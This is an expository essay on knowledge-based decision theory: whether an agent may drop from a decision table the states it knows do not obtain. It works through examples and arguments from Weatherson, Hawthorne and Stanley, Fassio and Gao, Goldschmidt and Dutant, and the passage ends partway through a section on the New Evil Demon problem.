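# Knowledge-based decision theory and AI agents with partial knowledge

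## Decision tables and what it is to know something

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind an agent's choices, large or small, where an agent is anything that can deliberate and act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the orthodox view that an agent unsure what its options will lead to should prefer the option with the greatest expected value. To work out an expected value, though, the agent must first list the ways the world might be, and no usable list includes every possibility. Somebody deciding whether to walk to work considers rain, but not an ice storm in June or the world ending before she arrives.

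Knowledge-based decision theory is the view that an agent may leave out of a decision table exactly those possibilities that it knows do not obtain. The view relies on the notions of a decision table and of knowledge, both of which need careful explanation.

### Acts, states and outcomes

A decision table is a grid in which each row is an act the agent could do and each column is a state, a way the world might be in the respects that matter to the decision. Each cell gives the outcome of doing that row's act in that column's state. The agent has no control over which state is actual. No two states can hold together, and between them the states should cover all the possibilities. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, traces the standard format to the statistician Leonard Savage, who published his theory of choice in 1954.

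Outcomes can be anything the agent cares about, so calculating with them requires giving them numbers. These numbers are called utilities, and they come from the agent's preferences over gambles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday. You would be just as happy with Bangkok for certain as with a lottery that gives you a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok therefore has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are not.

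The remaining ingredient is a probability for each state. The expected utility of an act is then the average of the utilities in its row, with each utility weighted by the probability of its column:

EU(act) = P(state 1) × u(act, state 1) + P(state 2) × u(act, state 2) + …

In an example from Weatherson's *Knowledge* (2024), a man called Ragnar can walk to work or take the bus, and he cares about whether he gets wet.

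| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 5 |
| Bus | 3 | 4 |

Let the probability of rain be 0.4. Walking has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the bus has 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6. So Ragnar should take the bus, even though it probably won't rain and walking is better if it doesn't. Compared with the bus, walking is 1 better if the day is dry and 3 worse if it is wet, so it has the higher expected utility only when dry weather is more than three times as likely as rain, meaning the probability of rain is below 0.25.

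Now suppose Ragnar knows that it is dry and will stay dry until he gets to work. We can then remove the rain column from the table. In the remaining column, walking has a value of 5 and the other option has a value of 4, so he should walk. His tastes and options are the same, but removing the rain state has changed the right choice.

Some comparisons between acts need no probabilities. One act strictly dominates another if it does better in every state. It weakly dominates the other if it does better in some states and worse in none. Neither of Ragnar's options dominates the other, but suppose there is also a second bus, which drops him two streets from his office. On a dry day he doesn't mind the extra walk, so both buses are worth 4. On a wet day the second bus is worth only 2. The first bus then weakly dominates the second. Ragnar can't lose by preferring it, and he might gain. This reasoning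 is safe only if his choice doesn't affect which state he is in. Weak dominance, too, depends on which columns are in the table. If Ragnar knows that it is dry, the table loses its wet column, the only one in which the buses differ, and he has no reason to prefer either.

Weatherson distinguishes two uses of a decision table. A theorist can use it as a criterion of rightness, to judge whether what Ragnar did was rational, even if Ragnar never thought about utilities. In simple cases, Ragnar can also use it as a deliberation procedure. Dominance makes this second use much easier, because he only has to compare cells.

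### Leaving a state out

Savage wanted each state to settle everything relevant to the agent. A table with such states would have an enormous number of columns. For example, the exact amount of money in Thoma's bank account would matter to her decision whether to spend a year living on a boat. Savage called such a problem a "grand world" problem. Real agents use small-world tables, in which one column stands for many finer states.

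Lumping states together differs from leaving one out. Ragnar's table covers "dry and sunny" and "dry and cloudy" under the label "dry", but it doesn't cover snow at all. Weatherson lists ten ways a table can misrepresent a choice. Some concern the utilities, the probabilities and the rows. Of those that concern the columns, two matter most for the question of knowledge. A table can lack a state that belongs in it, as Ragnar's does if it might snow, or include one that doesn't, such as a dry column when it is already raining heavily as he puts on his coat.

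It is harder than it looks to say when leaving a column out of a decision table is a mistake. Weatherson (2012), in *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, imagines a teacher, Professor Dec, who uses two bets to teach her class about dominance. In one state the first bet loses $200 and the second loses $100. In the other state the first wins $1,000 and the second wins $1,500. The second bet therefore strictly dominates the first. But a student called Dom wants to add a third column, for a state in which a vengeful God is about to end the world and will send everyone who took the first bet to heaven and everyone who took the second to hell. With that column added, the second bet no longer dominates. Professor Dec can't exclude Dom's state just because it is very improbable, since dominance takes no account of probabilities, so she needs some other reason to leave it out of the table.

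A decision table can mislead an agent even if everything in it is true. In another of Weatherson's examples, Alice is holding a token, and her decision table has two acts. She can put the token on the table in front of her and win $1,000, or put it in her pocket and win nothing. Every entry is correct, but the entries omit that Alice is in a casino, that the table in front of her is a roulette table, and that putting the token down means betting $1,000 on number 28 at a chance of 1 in 38. The number 28 will come up, but Alice has no way of knowing that, and it would be foolish of her to bet. So the agent's relation to the facts behind a decision table matters, and knowledge is one candidate for the right relation.

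### What it takes to know something

Philosophers in this debate use "know" more or less as everyone does, and they emphasize that knowledge is factive, meaning that you can only know what is true. If a shop is shut, you can believe that it is open, even for excellent reasons, but you can't know it. If you said you knew it was open, your claim to know was also false.

A belief can be true without being knowledge, as Alice's case suggests. If she had convinced herself that 28 was coming up because her birthday is on the 28th, her belief would have been true, but she wouldn't have known it. Adding good reasons is not enough either. Suppose Ragnar reads a forecast of dry weather in a newspaper that he has every reason to think is today's. The paper is last week's, but today happens to be dry too. His belief that today is dry is reasonable, but it is true by luck, and most philosophers deny that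 he knows it. Such examples are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two of them in 1963. Weatherson takes them to show that a justified true belief need not be knowledge.

High probability isn't enough for knowledge either, at least on the usual view. Someone with one ticket in a big lottery can be nearly sure, with good reason, that it will lose, but she doesn't know that it will before the draw. Fassio and Gao mention in *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?* that people naturally appeal to this lack of knowledge when they criticise a choice. For example, they might say that it would be irrational for her to sell the ticket because she doesn't know that it won't win.

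Certainty is easy to confuse with knowledge because the word has two uses. Moon's *Certainty* separates psychological certainty, which is being completely sure, from epistemic certainty, which depends on how good one's epistemic position is, however sure one feels. Psychological certainty doesn't amount to knowledge. Fassio and Gao quote an example of Daniel Greco's in which a man, fully convinced that Martians are conspiring against him, buys large amounts of tin foil to make hats that will shield him from their mind-scrambling rays. His beliefs may fit together perfectly. If he drew up a decision table, he would include no column in which there are no Martians, and by that table the foil would be worth buying. But he doesn't know that Martians are conspiring against him, because there is no such conspiracy.

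The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on certainty allows that a person may also feel less sure than she is entitled to, because her belief can have the best possible standing without her realising it. Philosophers have long disputed whether knowledge requires either kind of certainty. *Knowledge And Certainty* (2008) notes that sceptics have used the claim that it does to argue that people know hardly anything, since they are certain of hardly anything. Fassio and Gao side with the many philosophers who reject the claim, and treat rational certainty as neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge.

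### Knowledge as a set of states

To connect knowledge to decision tables, we need to describe knowledge in terms of states. The usual method comes from the logician Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work. It treats a proposition as the set of states in which the proposition is true, so "It is dry" is the set of dry states. If the actual state is w, the agent's knowledge set, K(w), is the set of states compatible with everything the agent knows in w. The agent knows a proposition in w if the proposition is true in every state in K(w).

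Goldschmidt, in *Foundations for Knowledge-Based Decision Theories*, uses an example with three yes-or-no questions: whether it snowed in Jerusalem in 2013, whether Vivaldi wrote music for the mandolin, and whether the Celtics will win this year's basketball finals. The possible combinations of answers give eight states. An agent who knows only that it snowed has a knowledge set containing the four states in which it did. If she then learns that Vivaldi wrote for the mandolin, two states remain. If she instead forgets about the snow, her knowledge set returns to all eight. The more an agent knows, the fewer states her knowledge set contains.

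Knowledge is factive, meaning that everything the agent knows in w is true in w. Nothing the agent knows can therefore exclude w, so K(w) always contains w. Suppose it is raining and Ragnar, misled by the old newspaper, is sure that it is dry. However good his reasons are, his knowledge set still contains the rain state, because that is the actual state. The tin-foil buyer's knowledge set likewise contains a state without Martians, though he considers no such state when he plans.

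The set can differ from one state to another. If Ragnar has a clear view of the street, K(dry) contains only dry states and K(rain) only rainy ones. If the blinds are down and he has no other information, each set contains both dry and rainy states. A separate question is whether an agent that doesn't know something always knows that it doesn't, an assumption logicians call negative introspection.

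The model makes the large idealisation that agents know all the consequences of what they know. If an agent knows one proposition and a second follows from it, the second is true wherever the first is, hence throughout K(w), and so the agent counts as knowing it too. Real people don't know all such consequences. The smallest prime above a million is 1,000,003, which follows from arithmetic that most adults learned at school, but very few of them know it. Dutant, in *Knowledge-first Evidentialism about Rationality*, adopts the idealisation for simplicity and warns against reading anything into the remote consequences of what a table contains. Goldschmidt calls it substantial, though he suspects that standard decision theory has much the same problem, since an agent who is certain of some premises must, by the laws of probability, be certain of everything they entail. That seems right, so the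 idealisation gives little reason to prefer one theory to the other. It is still a reason to be careful with examples in which an agent's difficulty is that it hasn't thought something through.

### Probabilities given what one knows

An agent that learns something has to revise the probabilities of the states it has left. The tool for this is conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that falls on cases where A is true as well:

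P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The ratio is undefined if B has probability 0. If B is everything the agent knows, each proposition the agent knows has probability 1 given B. In Fassio and Gao's example, a man knows that he is wearing a blue shirt. Because this is part of what he knows, the probability that his shirt is blue, given everything he knows, is 1.

Ragnar can use this when he knows something about the weather but not everything. Suppose his 0.4 probability of rain is made up of 0.3 for a downpour and 0.1 for drizzle, with the same utilities as before for both. If he then learns that there won't be a downpour, the remaining states had a total probability of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so drizzle now has probability 0.1/0.7, about 0.14, and dry weather has about 0.86. Walking has an expected utility of about 4.3 and the bus about 3.9, so he should walk, although he doesn't know that he will stay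 dry.

Removing a state from the table gives the same expected utilities as keeping it with probability 0 because, as Comesaña points out in *A Note on Knowledge-First Decision Theory and Practical Adequacy*, a state with probability 0 has no effect on the calculation. But the choice can matter for dominance. The two buses in the earlier example were equally good on a dry day. If the rain column stays in the table with probability 0, both buses have an expected utility of 4, but the first still weakly dominates the second because it does better in the rain column. If that column is removed, the two are tied.

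## Knowledge-based decision theory and the case for it

In every version of knowledge-based decision theory, what an agent should do depends on what it knows. The versions differ over where the probabilities come from and whether states that the agent can rule out should be dropped from the decision table or kept in it with probability 0.

### Versions of the theory

Fassio and Gao name Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) as a precursor, but the most common form of the theory relies on an idea of Timothy Williamson's. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argued that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. If so, the probability of a proposition on her evidence is its probability given her knowledge:

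evidential probability of p = P(p | K)

Here K is everything she knows. P is a prior, a probability function that fixes how strongly any body of evidence would support any proposition. Evidential probability measures this support, not how confident she is. It isn't a long-run frequency either, since she may not know the frequencies. According to the theory, she should choose the act with the greatest expected utility, using P(state | K) as the probability of each state.

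The prior stays the same throughout the agent's life, and only K changes. Goldschmidt points out that this lets the theory handle forgetting. When Ragnar learned that there would be no downpour, his probability of dry weather rose from 0.6 to about 0.86. If he forgets this, we conditionalise the prior on what he still knows, and his probability of dry weather returns to 0.6. If he had to start from his latest probabilities instead, his probability of a downpour would stay at 0 even after he forgot, because conditionalising never raises a probability from 0.

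Hawthorne and Stanley's *Knowledge and Action* (2008) starts from reasons instead. Their basic rule is that you should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if you know it. Knowing it isn't enough, since most of what anyone knows has no bearing on the choice at hand. So they call a choice p-dependent if the best option given p differs from the best option given not-p. When a choice is p-dependent, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason if and only if you know p. Ragnar's choice depends in this way on whether it is dry. The rule permits him to use what he knows but doesn't require him to use all of it.

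Hawthorne and Stanley think this rule fits best with a decision theory in which everything the agent knows has probability 1. They take no position on whether evidence is knowledge. Goldschmidt notes that giving probability 1 to what an agent knows does not determine how its other probabilities should change when it learns something, whereas using P(p | K) does.

In 2012 Weatherson proposed a stricter rule about the decision table. A state should be left out if and only if the agent knows that it doesn't obtain, and an entry such as "$1,500" belongs in its cell if and only if the agent knows that she would get that amount. Fassio and Gao observe that this can differ from calculating with P(p | K) if the agent's knowledge leaves open a state that has probability 0. Suppose a fair coin will be flipped forever and you can have one of two free tickets. One is worthless, and the other pays £100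 if every toss lands heads. The probability of all heads is 0, so each ticket has an expected value of 0. But all heads is possible, and if you don't know that it won't happen, Weatherson's rule keeps it in the table, so the second ticket weakly dominates the first.

Weatherson has since become more cautious, and in 2024 he defended only half of the rule, which he calls Knowledge Allows Exclusion: if you know that a possibility doesn't obtain, you may use a table without it. He leaves open whether anything besides knowledge could justify leaving it out, and he now rejects Williamson's claim that evidence is knowledge. Others have changed the theory in different ways. Moritz Schulz demands more than plain knowledge when the stakes are high, and Sarah Moss allows the content of knowledge to be probabilities.

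### "You didn't know that"

The best-known argument for the theory begins with how people criticise each other's choices. In one of Hawthorne and Stanley's examples, Hannah and Sarah have a restaurant reservation that won't be held for long. Hannah follows a hunch down a street, and the restaurant isn't there. Sarah can complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, since she didn't know the restaurant was there. In another, a man drops his health insurance to save money, and his mother objects that he doesn't know he won't fall ill. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe can be accused of negligence, and it is no defence that the needle turned out to be safe or that he was very confident it was.

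Hawthorne and Stanley argue that these critics are asking for more than justified belief. In their example, a soldier goes missing for years, and his wife reasonably concludes that he is dead and remarries. When he comes back from captivity, he can fairly complain that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing that he had died, however justified her belief was. This is good evidence that justified belief isn't enough. But her belief was also false, so the example doesn't show that she needed knowledge rather than justified true belief.

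Giving known propositions probability 1 goes a step further than these criticisms. Hawthorne and Stanley argue for it by considering a rival proposal from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, on which, if you know p, your preferences should be the same as they would be given p, even if the probability of p is below 1. Suppose you want to do something that is worth £19 to you, but two laws may each impose a £10 fine for it. You think each law has a 0.9 probability of being in force, and that there is a 0.8 probability that both are. The expected fine is £18, so you should go ahead. Given that one particular law is in force, the expected fine is about £18.89, and you should still go ahead. But given that both are in force, the fine is £20, and you shouldn't.

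So you could pass the test for knowing that each law is in force but fail it for knowing that both are, even if you had put the two together. This can't happen if everything you know has probability 1, because two propositions with probability 1 also have probability 1 together. The argument only has force for people who think we can always extend our knowledge by combining things we know. Hawthorne and Stanley think so, but they acknowledge that many epistemologists don't.

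Fassio and Gao accept that everyday criticism connects knowledge with action, but deny that it supports knowledge-based decision theory. In their example, Naoko has one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $4,000 prize, and someone offers her 50 cents for it. The ticket is worth 40 cents on average, so under the theory she should sell. Yet people would say that she shouldn't, because she doesn't know that her ticket will lose.

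In Hawthorne and Stanley's lottery, someone offers the owner one cent for a ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $5,000. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so the theory gives the intuitive answer. But this answer depends on the price as well as on what the owner knows, and Fassio and Gao's example raises the price. The intuition about Naoko isn't very firm, though. Fassio and Gao admit that orthodox decision theory has the same consequence and that people's intuitions about lotteries may be wrong.

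Their examples about blame are harder to dismiss. In one, from Lara Buchak, somebody takes your phone while you are out of a seminar room. Only Jake and Barbara were there, and you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. It could be sensible to bet that Jake did it, but not to blame him. Similarly, suppose that 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner is innocent. A jury has to decide whether to punish one of the 100, picked at random.

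| | He is guilty (0.99) | He is innocent (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Punish him | 1 | −100 |
| Don't punish him | −1 | 0 |

Punishing him has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, and not punishing him has −0.99. So the jury should punish him, although it doesn't know that he is guilty. Even if punishing an innocent man is much worse than −100, a big enough yard gives the same result for any finite number.

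Hawthorne and Stanley distinguish what it is rational to do from what you may treat as your reason for doing it. This helps to explain what has gone wrong when you sell a lottery ticket on the grounds that it will lose. If the ticket has an expected return of $2 and someone offers you $5 for it, you should sell, but you shouldn't treat the claim that it will lose as your reason, because you don't know that. Everyday criticism is often about people's reasons, which expected utility doesn't assess because it only ranks acts.

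Fassio and Gao suggest a similar diagnosis. Someone who reasons from what she knows can know the odds that Jake is guilty and still deny that these odds are a good reason to blame him. In a decision table, the odds automatically count as weights. Fassio and Gao conclude that the rule about reasons can explain everyday criticism by itself. The rule also covers choices under uncertainty, since you can know that rain is likely and treat this as your reason to take an umbrella, so they think a knowledge-based decision theory would be redundant.

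That goes too far, because the rule about reasons doesn't settle how likely rain has to be before you should take the umbrella. Hawthorne and Stanley leave such questions to expected utility theory. If you come to a fork in the road and the restaurant is on the left with probability 0.7, it may be rational to go left, but that depends on your other options and the drawbacks of each. Rich (2021) argues that a knowledge norm would matter far less if it applied only when people are certain, and that its supporters need to explain how it relates to expected utility theory. So everyday criticism is evidence that knowledge matters to choice, but only weak evidence for calculating with P(p | K).

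### How textbooks set up a problem

Weatherson's 2012 argument is about what teachers assume when they write a decision table on the board. Professor Dec's student Dom wanted to add a column for a vengeful God. Another student, Stu, doesn't trust people to pay out on bets of more than $1,000, so he doubts that the bet with a $1,500 prize is better than the one with a $1,000 prize. Professor Dec can't say that Stu has the facts wrong, since he agrees that the bet would pay $1,500 and only thinks that it might not.

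Weatherson's explanation is that Professor Dec assumed that the person choosing knows what each bet would pay and knows that one of the two states obtains. Stu and Dom imagined someone who doesn't know these things, so they were solving a different problem. If a decision table ordinarily presupposes this kind of knowledge, it should leave out any state that the agent knows doesn't obtain.

Weatherson argues that the presupposition can't be as strong as certainty, because people are certain of so little that decision theory would almost never apply to them. He admits that he has no clear counterexample to the weaker view that it is only justified true belief. He replies that knowledge is a more natural category, and that we should prefer to attribute natural categories to people when we interpret what they leave unsaid. That is a fairly weak reason to choose between two theories of rational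 choice, even if it is a good one for interpreting Professor Dec.

He has a better argument against the idea that you may leave out any state that wouldn't change your decision. Luc has $1,000, and a casino offers him a $10 bet on roulette with a $400 prize and a 1 in 38 chance of winning. His utility is the square root of the amount of money he has. Winning would raise it from about 31.62 to 37.42, and losing would lower it to 31.46. He stands to gain about 36.5 times what he stands to lose, but the odds against him are 37 to 1, so he should narrowly refuse. He should also refuse if he is certain to lose. Leaving out the state in which he wins therefore doesn't change his decision, but it makes a very close choice look obvious. If the bet were $1 for a $40 prize, he should accept it.

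In Weatherson's 2024 argument for Knowledge Allows Exclusion, two ice cream trucks have to choose spots on a beach at the same time. There are five spots in a row with two customers at each. Customers go to the nearest truck and split evenly if the trucks are equally near. The table shows how many ice creams you would sell.

| Your spot | Rival at 1 | Rival at 2 | Rival at 3 | Rival at 4 | Rival at 5 |
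|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Spot 2 strictly dominates spot 1, and spot 4 strictly dominates spot 5. Spot 3 doesn't dominate spot 2, because if your rival is at spot 1, you would sell eight at spot 2 and only seven at spot 3. But if you know that your rival has the same table and never chooses a dominated option, you know that your rival won't be at spot 1 or spot 5. With those columns deleted, spot 3 dominates every other spot. Weatherson thinks this is plainly good reasoning, and that it would be a fallacy unless knowing that a state doesn't obtain entitled you to delete it.

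The example is less decisive than he suggests. Spot 3 sells one more than spot 2 in every column except the first, where it sells one fewer. So spot 3 is a better choice than spot 2 whenever the probability that your rival is at spot 1 is below a half, and a better choice than spot 4 whenever the probability that your rival is at spot 5 is below a half. Someone who keeps all five columns and thinks the end spots are unlikely will also choose spot 3. Knowledge is enough to make reasoning by dominance safe here, but you can make the right choice without deleting anything.

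An opponent could refuse to leave out any state, and add a "none of the above" column to every table. Weatherson replies that there is often no sensible value to put in that column. Suppose you are planning a big party in Las Vegas for the Super Bowl, and your table has a column for each of the 32 teams that could win. The party will be a disaster if the game is cancelled, but it may be a triumph if a new team joins mid-season and wins. The value of "none of the above" depends on the relative probabilities of such bizarre events, and you have no idea what those are. This is a serious practical reason to exclude some states, but it doesn't by itself make knowledge the standard, because it is also a reason to exclude states you merely find too strange to think about.

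Fassio and Gao don't examine these arguments in detail. They set aside defences of the theory that depend on other controversial views, including Weatherson's, because he uses the theory to support the view that what you know depends partly on your interests. That may be a reason to worry about what his argument implies, but it doesn't identify a mistake in it. Blackson (2016), in *Against Weatherson on How to Frame a Decision Problem*, attacks the rule directly. He agrees that some rational decisions would look irrational if the table included states the agent knows not to obtain, but he uses a counterexample to argue that this isn't true of every rational decision.

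### Between belief and chance

The theory also seems to avoid problems that two alternatives face. If the right probabilities were an agent's credences (its degrees of belief), then Daniel Greco's Martian conspiracy theorist would be rational to buy his tin foil. If they were objective chances, people would have to act on chances they have never heard of. In Fassio and Gao's example, the objective chance of rain is high, but all the forecasts you know about make rain very unlikely, so it would be irrational for you to carry an umbrella. Probabilities given what you know seem to give the right answer in both cases.

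Fassio and Gao argue that knowledge-based decision theory faces a problem like the one raised by the conspiracy theorist. In an example they adapt from John Gibbons, Grace is looking for her keys, which she remembers leaving somewhere in the dining room. She looks straight at them, in plain sight on an otherwise empty table, but forms no new beliefs and goes on searching elsewhere. Without new beliefs, she has no new knowledge. If there are five places in the room where the keys could be, the probability that they are on the table, given what she knows, is still only 1/5. The theory therefore implies that it is rational for her to keep searching. Fassio and Gao find this as hard to accept as the claim that it is rational to buy the foil.

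One could reply that seeing the keys destroys some of Grace's knowledge about where they might be, but that wouldn't help, because with less knowledge she would have even more places to consider. Another reply is to use what she is in a position to know, which includes the fact that the keys are on the table. But a person can be in a position to know each of two things without being in a position to know both together. Grace might be in a position to know some facts that make p 90% likely, and other facts that make it 10% likely, but not the two sets combined. There would then be no single probability of p to put in the decision table.

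Fassio and Gao concede that some philosophers think Grace is rational. A defender of the theory could also say that Grace's mistake is in what she believes, and that her choice to keep searching is fine given what she knows. But a defender of actual credences can likewise say that the conspiracy theorist's beliefs are crazy but that he is right to buy the foil given those beliefs. If the reply works for Grace, it works for him too, and his case is no longer a reason to prefer knowledge to credence. This seems to be the strongest point in Fassio and Gao's critique.

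Knowledge-based decision theory can also be compared with a more objective theory that uses physical chances. You are offered a bet in which you win $10 if a coin lands heads and lose $20 if it lands tails. As far as you know, the coin is fair, so the bet has an expected value of −$5 and you should refuse it under the knowledge-based theory. In fact the coin has two heads, so under the theory that uses physical chances you should accept, and you would win $10. An agent who followed the physical chances would end up much richer in the long run.

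Moss suggests that knowledge-based standards can still guide how we judge other people's choices and our own past ones. Fassio and Gao reply with a well-known example. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and you don't know which. Blocking the right shaft will save all ten, but blocking the wrong one will kill them all. If you block neither, one will die. Given what you know, blocking either shaft saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine, so you should block neither. But an adviser who knew where the miners were would tell you to block their shaft. If you later learned where they were, you might well say you should have blocked it.

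These objections are weaker than the one about Grace. Following chances she doesn't know would unsurprisingly make someone richer, but nobody can do that. On any theory based on your evidence, the adviser's recommendation would differ just as much from what is rational for you. Fassio and Gao also point out that scientists rightly calculate with Newtonian mechanics, which they know to be false. But a scientist can know that the Newtonian answer is close enough for her purposes and rely on that knowledge. The rest of their criticism is still important. Supporters of the theory can't just show that actual credences and physical chances are bad standards, because there are many other standards in between.

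### Deriving the theory from preferences

Goldschmidt agrees that the usual arguments leave a gap, because even if you should act only on reasons you know, it doesn't obviously follow that you should maximise expected utility, let alone with P(p | K). In his 2024 paper, he tries to close the gap with a representation theorem, a proof that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if it maximised expected utility.

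Orthodox decision theory studies a single set of preferences, whereas Goldschmidt studies the preferences an agent would have under each body of knowledge it could have. For a knowledge set E, he writes f ≽_E g to mean that the agent would like act f at least as much as act g if it knew E and nothing more. For example, Ragnar prefers the bus when he knows only that it will be wet or dry, but he prefers to walk when he knows that it will be dry. A knowledge-based decision theory is a claim about how such preferences should relate to one another.

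Goldschmidt uses seven axioms. Three of them come from Savage's theory and apply to the agent's preferences when its knowledge set contains every state. Roughly, these are that a bigger prize doesn't change which of two events the agent would rather bet on, that the agent isn't indifferent between everything, and that we can divide the states finely enough for changes in any one piece not to reverse a strict preference. The other four concern knowledge:

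- For each knowledge set, the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- The agent ranks outcomes in the same way whatever it knows.
- If two acts have the same outcome in every state in its knowledge set, the agent is indifferent between them.
- The agent satisfies the epistemic sure-thing principle.

Goldschmidt defends the second of these against an apparent counterexample. I might prefer running to swimming, and then change my mind on learning that I have a bad knee. Goldschmidt replies that "running" doesn't fully describe the outcome. I prefer running without pain to swimming, and swimming to running with pain, and learning about my knee changes neither preference. The indifference axiom is more controversial, because it permits you to ignore a disaster in any state you know doesn't obtain.

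Savage motivated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Republican was. So he decides to buy, even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage himself left knowledge out of his formal axiom, because he would have needed further axioms for it. Goldschmidt puts it back in. If D and R are the states in which each candidate wins, b is buying and n is not buying, the principle is:

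if b ≻_{D} n and b ≻_{R} n, then b ≻_{D, R} n

More generally, suppose a knowledge set is divided into a finite number of parts that don't overlap. If the agent would like f at least as much as g whichever part it learned, it should already like f at least as much as g. If it would also strictly prefer f on learning at least one of the parts, it should strictly prefer f now. Parts with probability 0 don't count.

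The theorem is that an agent satisfies all seven axioms if and only if there are one probability function P and one utility function u such that, for every knowledge set E with a probability above 0:

f ≽_E g if and only if EU(f | E) ≥ EU(g | E)

Here EU(f | E) is the sum of P(f leads to x | E) × u(x) over all possible outcomes x. In words, the agent always maximises expected utility, its utilities don't depend on what it knows, and it learns by conditionalising. P is unique, and u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

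Most of the proof connects what the agent would prefer if it knew E with what it prefers now. Suppose it would prefer f to g if it knew E. Each act has a version that is called off if E is false, and both versions then give the same consolation prize. If the agent knew E, it would prefer the called-off version of f, since the two versions are the same as f and g when E is true. If it knew that E was false, it would be indifferent, since both give the same prize. By the sure-thing principle, it must already prefer the called-off version of f. So its present preferences between called-off acts match what it would prefer if it knew E, and Savage's theorem supplies the probabilities and utilities.

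This improves on the argument from everyday criticism, because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an axiom. But it isn't yet a full defence of Williamson's version, because the theorem shows that the agent has some prior, but not that the prior is reasonable. The theorem also covers only knowledge sets with a probability above 0, so it doesn't apply to someone who learns exactly how an infinite series of coin tosses came out.

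Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry give an example in which the epistemic sure-thing principle fails. You are deciding whether to read a book or watch television. If you knew that A wrote the book, you would read it because it would remind you of A's other work, and likewise if you knew that B wrote it. But you know only that one of them wrote it, so reading it would not remind you of either's other work, and you would rather watch television. This preference is not irrational, but the principle implies that you should read the book.

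| | A wrote it and you know it | A wrote it and you don't know it | B wrote it and you know it | B wrote it and you don't know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Reminders of A's work | No reminders | Reminders of B's work | No reminders |
| Watch television | Television | Television | Television | Television |

This table poses no problem for orthodox decision theory, since reading is better in only two of the columns. It does pose one for the epistemic principle, because learning who wrote the book rules out a state and also changes what reading the book would be like. You also could never learn that you are in the second column. You can't know both that A wrote the book and that you don't know that A wrote it, because knowing the first would make the second false.

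Goldschmidt suggests that we might restrict the theory to choices whose outcomes don't depend on what the agent knows, though he allows that someone could treat the example as an argument against the theory. The restriction seems reasonable, but the theory may also handle some choices whose outcomes do depend on what the agent knows. If you know that you don't know who wrote the book, you can delete the first and third columns, and expected utility then correctly favours television. In this example, though, you can't work out your present preference from what you would prefer if you knew more.

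The restriction may also matter for the prisoner in the yard. Punishing him may be bad partly because the jury would not know that he is guilty. The outcome would then depend on what the jury knows, and Goldschmidt's derivation would give the jury no reason to follow the table that recommends punishment.

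## The mixed case: an argument against ruling out states by knowledge

The owner of a lottery ticket knows that she doesn't know whether it will lose, and she can choose accordingly. But people who make an honest mistake have no sign that they lack knowledge. This is a serious problem for knowledge-based decision theory, because the theory can give different advice to someone who knows something and someone who only seems to know it.

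### Sarah's car

Dutant begins with a pair of cases. In the first, Sarah remembers parking her car in front of her office, and so she knows that it is there. At the end of the day she decides to walk to that spot. In the second, everything seems the same to her and she makes the same decision, but somebody has stolen the car. The first is a Good case for the proposition that her car is in front of the office, because she knows it. The second is the matching Bad case, because the proposition is false but she blamelessly takes herself to know it.

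Walking to the spot seems just as sensible in the Bad case as in the Good case. The New Evil Demon intuition is the judgement that, in general, an agent is equally rational in both cases of such a pair. The name comes from an extreme version, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, first appeared in work by Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen in 1983 and by Cohen alone in 1984. In this version, somebody's experiences, memories and ways of reasoning have always matched yours exactly, but only because a demon is feeding her hallucinations. Descartes used a demon to ask whether you could know that you aren't its victim. The new problem is how the victim's beliefs compare with yours, given that you aren't one.

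The original target was reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it. The victim's ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, but most epistemologists who have discussed her think her beliefs are no less justified than yours. Ralph Wedgwood argued in 2002 that the same intuition counts against every theory on which justification depends on anything outside the person's own mind.

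Dutant's version of the intuition concerns rationality in the ordinary sense, where sensible behaviour contrasts with stupid or crazy behaviour, and it covers intentions as well as beliefs. This makes it harder to reject. You could hold that Sarah's belief about her car falls short of some standard because it is false, but it would be strange to say it was stupid of her to walk to where she had parked.

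Sarah's case does not by itself refute knowledge-based decision theory, as Dutant points out, following Timothy Williamson and others. The theory implies that, if her values stay the same, what is rational for her can change only if her knowledge changes. She does know less in the Bad case, but the theory doesn't imply that every change in her knowledge changes what is rational. In the Bad case she still knows that she parked in front of the office, and this may be reason enough to walk there. Even the demon's victim may know that she seems to remember parking there.

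A decision table shows how the loophole works. Suppose that walking to the spot has a utility of 1 if the car is there and 0 if it isn't, and that taking the bus home has a utility of 0.5 either way. In the Good case, walking has a utility of 1, so Sarah should walk. In the Bad case, her knowledge leaves open a state in which the car is gone, but cars rarely disappear during a working day. If that state has a probability of 0.001 given what she still knows, walking has an expected utility of 0.999, so she should still walk.

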